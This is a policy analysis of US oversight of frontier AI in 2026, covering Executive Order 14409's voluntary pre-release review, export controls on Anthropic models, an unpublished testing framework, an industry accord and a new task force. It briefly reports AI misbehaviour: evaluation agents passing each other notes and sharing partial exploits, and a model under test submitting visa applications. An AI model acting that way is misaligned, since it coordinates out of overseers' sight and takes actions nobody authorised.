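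The draft that reached Trump followed the Wiles and Bessent plan and would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in the air. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and told him that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan (Fortune, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026). Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also reportedly objected, while OpenAI supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech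 industry pushback*, 2026). Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of the American lead over China.

Chilson raised a more practical objection, pointing out that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, officials who spent 90 days on each would have had about six under review at any time. A 30-day review cuts that number to about two.

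Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded to critics that a company that takes part in a review releases its model later than one that doesn't, and that officials who help choose the first users can favor some companies over others. They accepted these drawbacks because they thought the threat from AI-powered hacking was serious. They also argued that if the order were abandoned, officials would still get access to the models through back channels, on terms set case by case, and that the White House would improvise under pressure after a major attack. Events in June largely bore out this prediction, although no major attack had occurred.

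Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides had persuaded him that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, and they had changed little of substance apart from cutting the review from 90 days to 30. Politico called this the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

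### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government computers and fixing software flaws. In section 3, which covers model testing, Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a benchmark and design a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies set a threshold, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers receive these assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn exactly why its model qualified.

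Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with them to choose those partners. This is meant to let hospitals, banks or utilities use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers have it. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though WIRED and others described them as coming before public release. If the partners had a model for a month before the public, the government could have it for up to a month before that.

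In section 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This stops officials from claiming a licensing power under section 3, but not from using powers they have under other laws.

| | Section 4.2 of Biden's order | Section 3 of Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations of training compute | Classified benchmark of hacking ability |
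| Compulsion | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| What officials receive | Written reports on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model |
| Timing | From planning onwards; quarterly under the proposed rule | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Agencies led by the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, with the NSA deciding which models qualify |
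| Legal basis | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | No specific statute |

Trump's trigger would catch a small model that hacks well, which a compute threshold can miss. But it depends only on hacking ability, so a model that hacks poorly would not qualify even if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Biden had also asked about biological weapons and self-replication.

Officials can learn far more from testing a model than from reading a company's summary of its own tests. But they may not hear of the model until it is nearly finished. Under Biden's order, they would have learned of the training run while the company was still planning it.

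The choice of agencies was odd, since CAISI already had agreements with the leading companies and had tested their models. Section 3 does not mention CAISI, although the Commerce Secretary has a consulting role through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer Axios's questions about this.

Section 3 of Trump's order is voluntary, so it needed no statute, and the legal objection to the reports Biden required does not apply to the order as written. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, welcomed the order but wanted Congress to make the review mandatory because it expected large companies to cut corners on safety, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review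 of top AI models*.

### Export controls and a managed launch

The voluntary approach lasted less than two weeks. Before officials had designed the framework, the administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable, over possible security risks. PYMNTS, drawing on Politico's reporting, said this blocked Anthropic from releasing its new product. But Fable seems to have been on sale already, since the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Politico describing its "forced takedown".

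Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain but do not directly forbid domestic sales. Still, a company that sells online access worldwide and employs people from many countries may find it hard to keep a model on the market for Americans alone. In May 2025 the administration had dropped a more predictable version of the same tool, Biden's rule on exporting model weights, which applied to any developer above a published threshold. The June controls singled out one company, which had already fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

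By 18 June, Anthropic and the administration were discussing whether to lift the controls. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), such cases fit a pattern in which the White House said that AI should not be regulated while shaping the industry by intervening in individual companies, with few published standards.

About a week later, the administration turned to OpenAI, pressing it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners that officials had approved, PYMNTS reported. This limit resembled the trusted-partner stage of the June order, but the order let developers and officials choose the partners together. Also, no framework existed yet. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the White House was overreacting to safety concerns it could have predicted.

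Officials were meanwhile negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

### A framework nobody can read

On 4 August, three days after the order's 60-day deadline, the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

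Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, and that a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies may submit a model for up to 30 days and should do so when it is nearly ready for launch. Several administration officials run the review, rather than a single agency.

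Submitted models stay in high-security environments that log who uses them, and the company's employees may have only limited access during the review. That limit would be notable because developers often use a model internally long before they sell it. But a review that starts when a model is close to launch misses most of that period. It would have come too late to catch the origins of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which the company traced to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving each other notes and sharing partial exploits.

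Models with open weights appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their American developers a review, but it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry US officials most. Some small developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. The complaint that rules favour large companies was weak when opponents made it about section 4.2, but it is stronger here because officials discussed the framework with only a handful of companies, whose smaller rivals can't read the result.

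Keeping a hacking benchmark secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the tests could train its model to fail them. That reason does not apply to the definitions, the deadlines or the names of the agencies in charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

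On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads or senior executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check whether they worked, and a committee of each board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while according to its text it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion.

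The accord is broader than the June order in one way, because auditors are supposed to monitor a company's controls all year, not just check one model before launch. It also moves the checking from the government to firms that the companies choose and pay.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In its first act, in October, it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and put it right immediately, which came closer to section 4.2 than anything else Trump had done. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cited a State Department spokesman who said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification would "not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a vice chair and a defence undersecretary, is to build a reporting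 system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In these reports, companies would tell the government what had gone wrong, whereas Biden wanted them to report what they planned to train and how their models had done on tests. But 21 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, his own officials were using much sharper language to demand reports than the Commerce Department ever had.

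The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what it calls "model control and accountability". Including biosecurity would begin to fill a gap in the June order, which dealt only with hacking. According to a White House account of the first meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

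On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls that stop models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline by signing contracts and publishing a plan.

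### What can a company refuse?

Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their description of that approach fits the events of June better than it fits the documents the administration has produced since.

On paper, a company can refuse nearly everything, including CAISI's tests. It can also release a covered frontier model without showing it to the NSA, and the June order sets no penalty for doing so. The accord is not legally binding either, although a company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might face a claim that it had misled its customers or investors. It is less clear whether a company can refuse to file incident reports. The task force made them sound compulsory but, as far as public accounts show, did not name a law that requires them.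 California's SB 53 probably would not have required a report either, since a few unwanted visa applications are not likely to count as a critical safety incident.

Anthropic could not refuse the export controls. If they rested on the same act as the 2025 rule on model weights, a wilful violation would have been a crime. OpenAI may have had a legal right to launch GPT-5.6 as it pleased, since accounts of the episode describe pressure rather than an order. But its executives had just seen the export controls imposed on Anthropic, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Those actions made a government request harder to refuse.

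The administration had also asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to new models. It changed its mind in October, and the Telegraph reported that developers could now give the institute access without running afoul of the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Companies probably would not have needed that reassurance if they had felt free to ignore the request.

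In December 2026, companies face a voluntary review, backed by powers that the government may or may not use. This still falls short of a licensing system, in which every developer needs permission, knows the criteria and can usually appeal a refusal. The arrangement may be lighter than Biden's reporting duty for a company on good terms with the White House, but it can be far heavier for one on bad terms. Because the framework is secret, outsiders have no good way to tell whether officials have asked anyone to hold back a model since August.

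### How the order's old opponents reacted

Thierer, who had opposed section 4.2 and accused Biden of putting AI in a "regulatory cage", applied the same principle to Trump. After the takedown of Fable, he told Politico that the plan to vet advanced models was "not voluntary at all". He objected to a system in which companies out of political favour might have to pull models off the world market late on a Friday afternoon. In August he told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy, and called the secret framework "de facto licensing".

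The Cato Institute's Juan Londoño also criticised the June order. Tom's Hardware reported that he objected to the part about trusted partners and warned that such involvement could lead to the government using it as a weapon.

Sacks can claim to have predicted much of this. He warned Trump in May that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, and weeks later companies were waiting for officials to let them release their models. But the coercion came from export law, not from the voluntary review, which did not exist yet. Trump could have used export law whether or not he had signed the order. Sacks had also expected a later administration, rather than Trump's, to abandon voluntarism.

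Marc Andreessen's reaction is harder to establish. Masnick wrote in early May that Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were still telling podcast audiences that Biden had wanted to destroy American AI innovation and that Trump had restored sanity. Newspapers had already reported the plans for a government review, but the export controls came a month later, so these remarks are not evidence of what either man thinks of the controls.

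Unnamed executives at the leading AI companies told Politico in late June that Trump's ad hoc oversight was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and they asked for formal rules, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). The executives had an interest in saying this while they were negotiating the framework, but their complaint is easy to believe, because a company can't plan for a call from the White House in the week of a launch the way it can for a quarterly questionnaire.

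The new arrangements also have defenders outside the administration. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim argued in April that no developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release, because the public then has to rely on a private company's assessment of its own product. A source quoted by Axios in June said that companies have a commercial reason to boast about what their models can do, so the government needs to be able to check their claims. Both are good arguments for government testing, and section 4.2 would not have addressed either concern because it relied on the companies' own results.

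These arguments give weaker support to the way the administration has handled testing. Government testing is useful only if people can trust the testers, and the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If its findings pass through the White House, which also decides which companies to restrict, it will be hard to tell whether a bad result for a company out of favour is a punishment.
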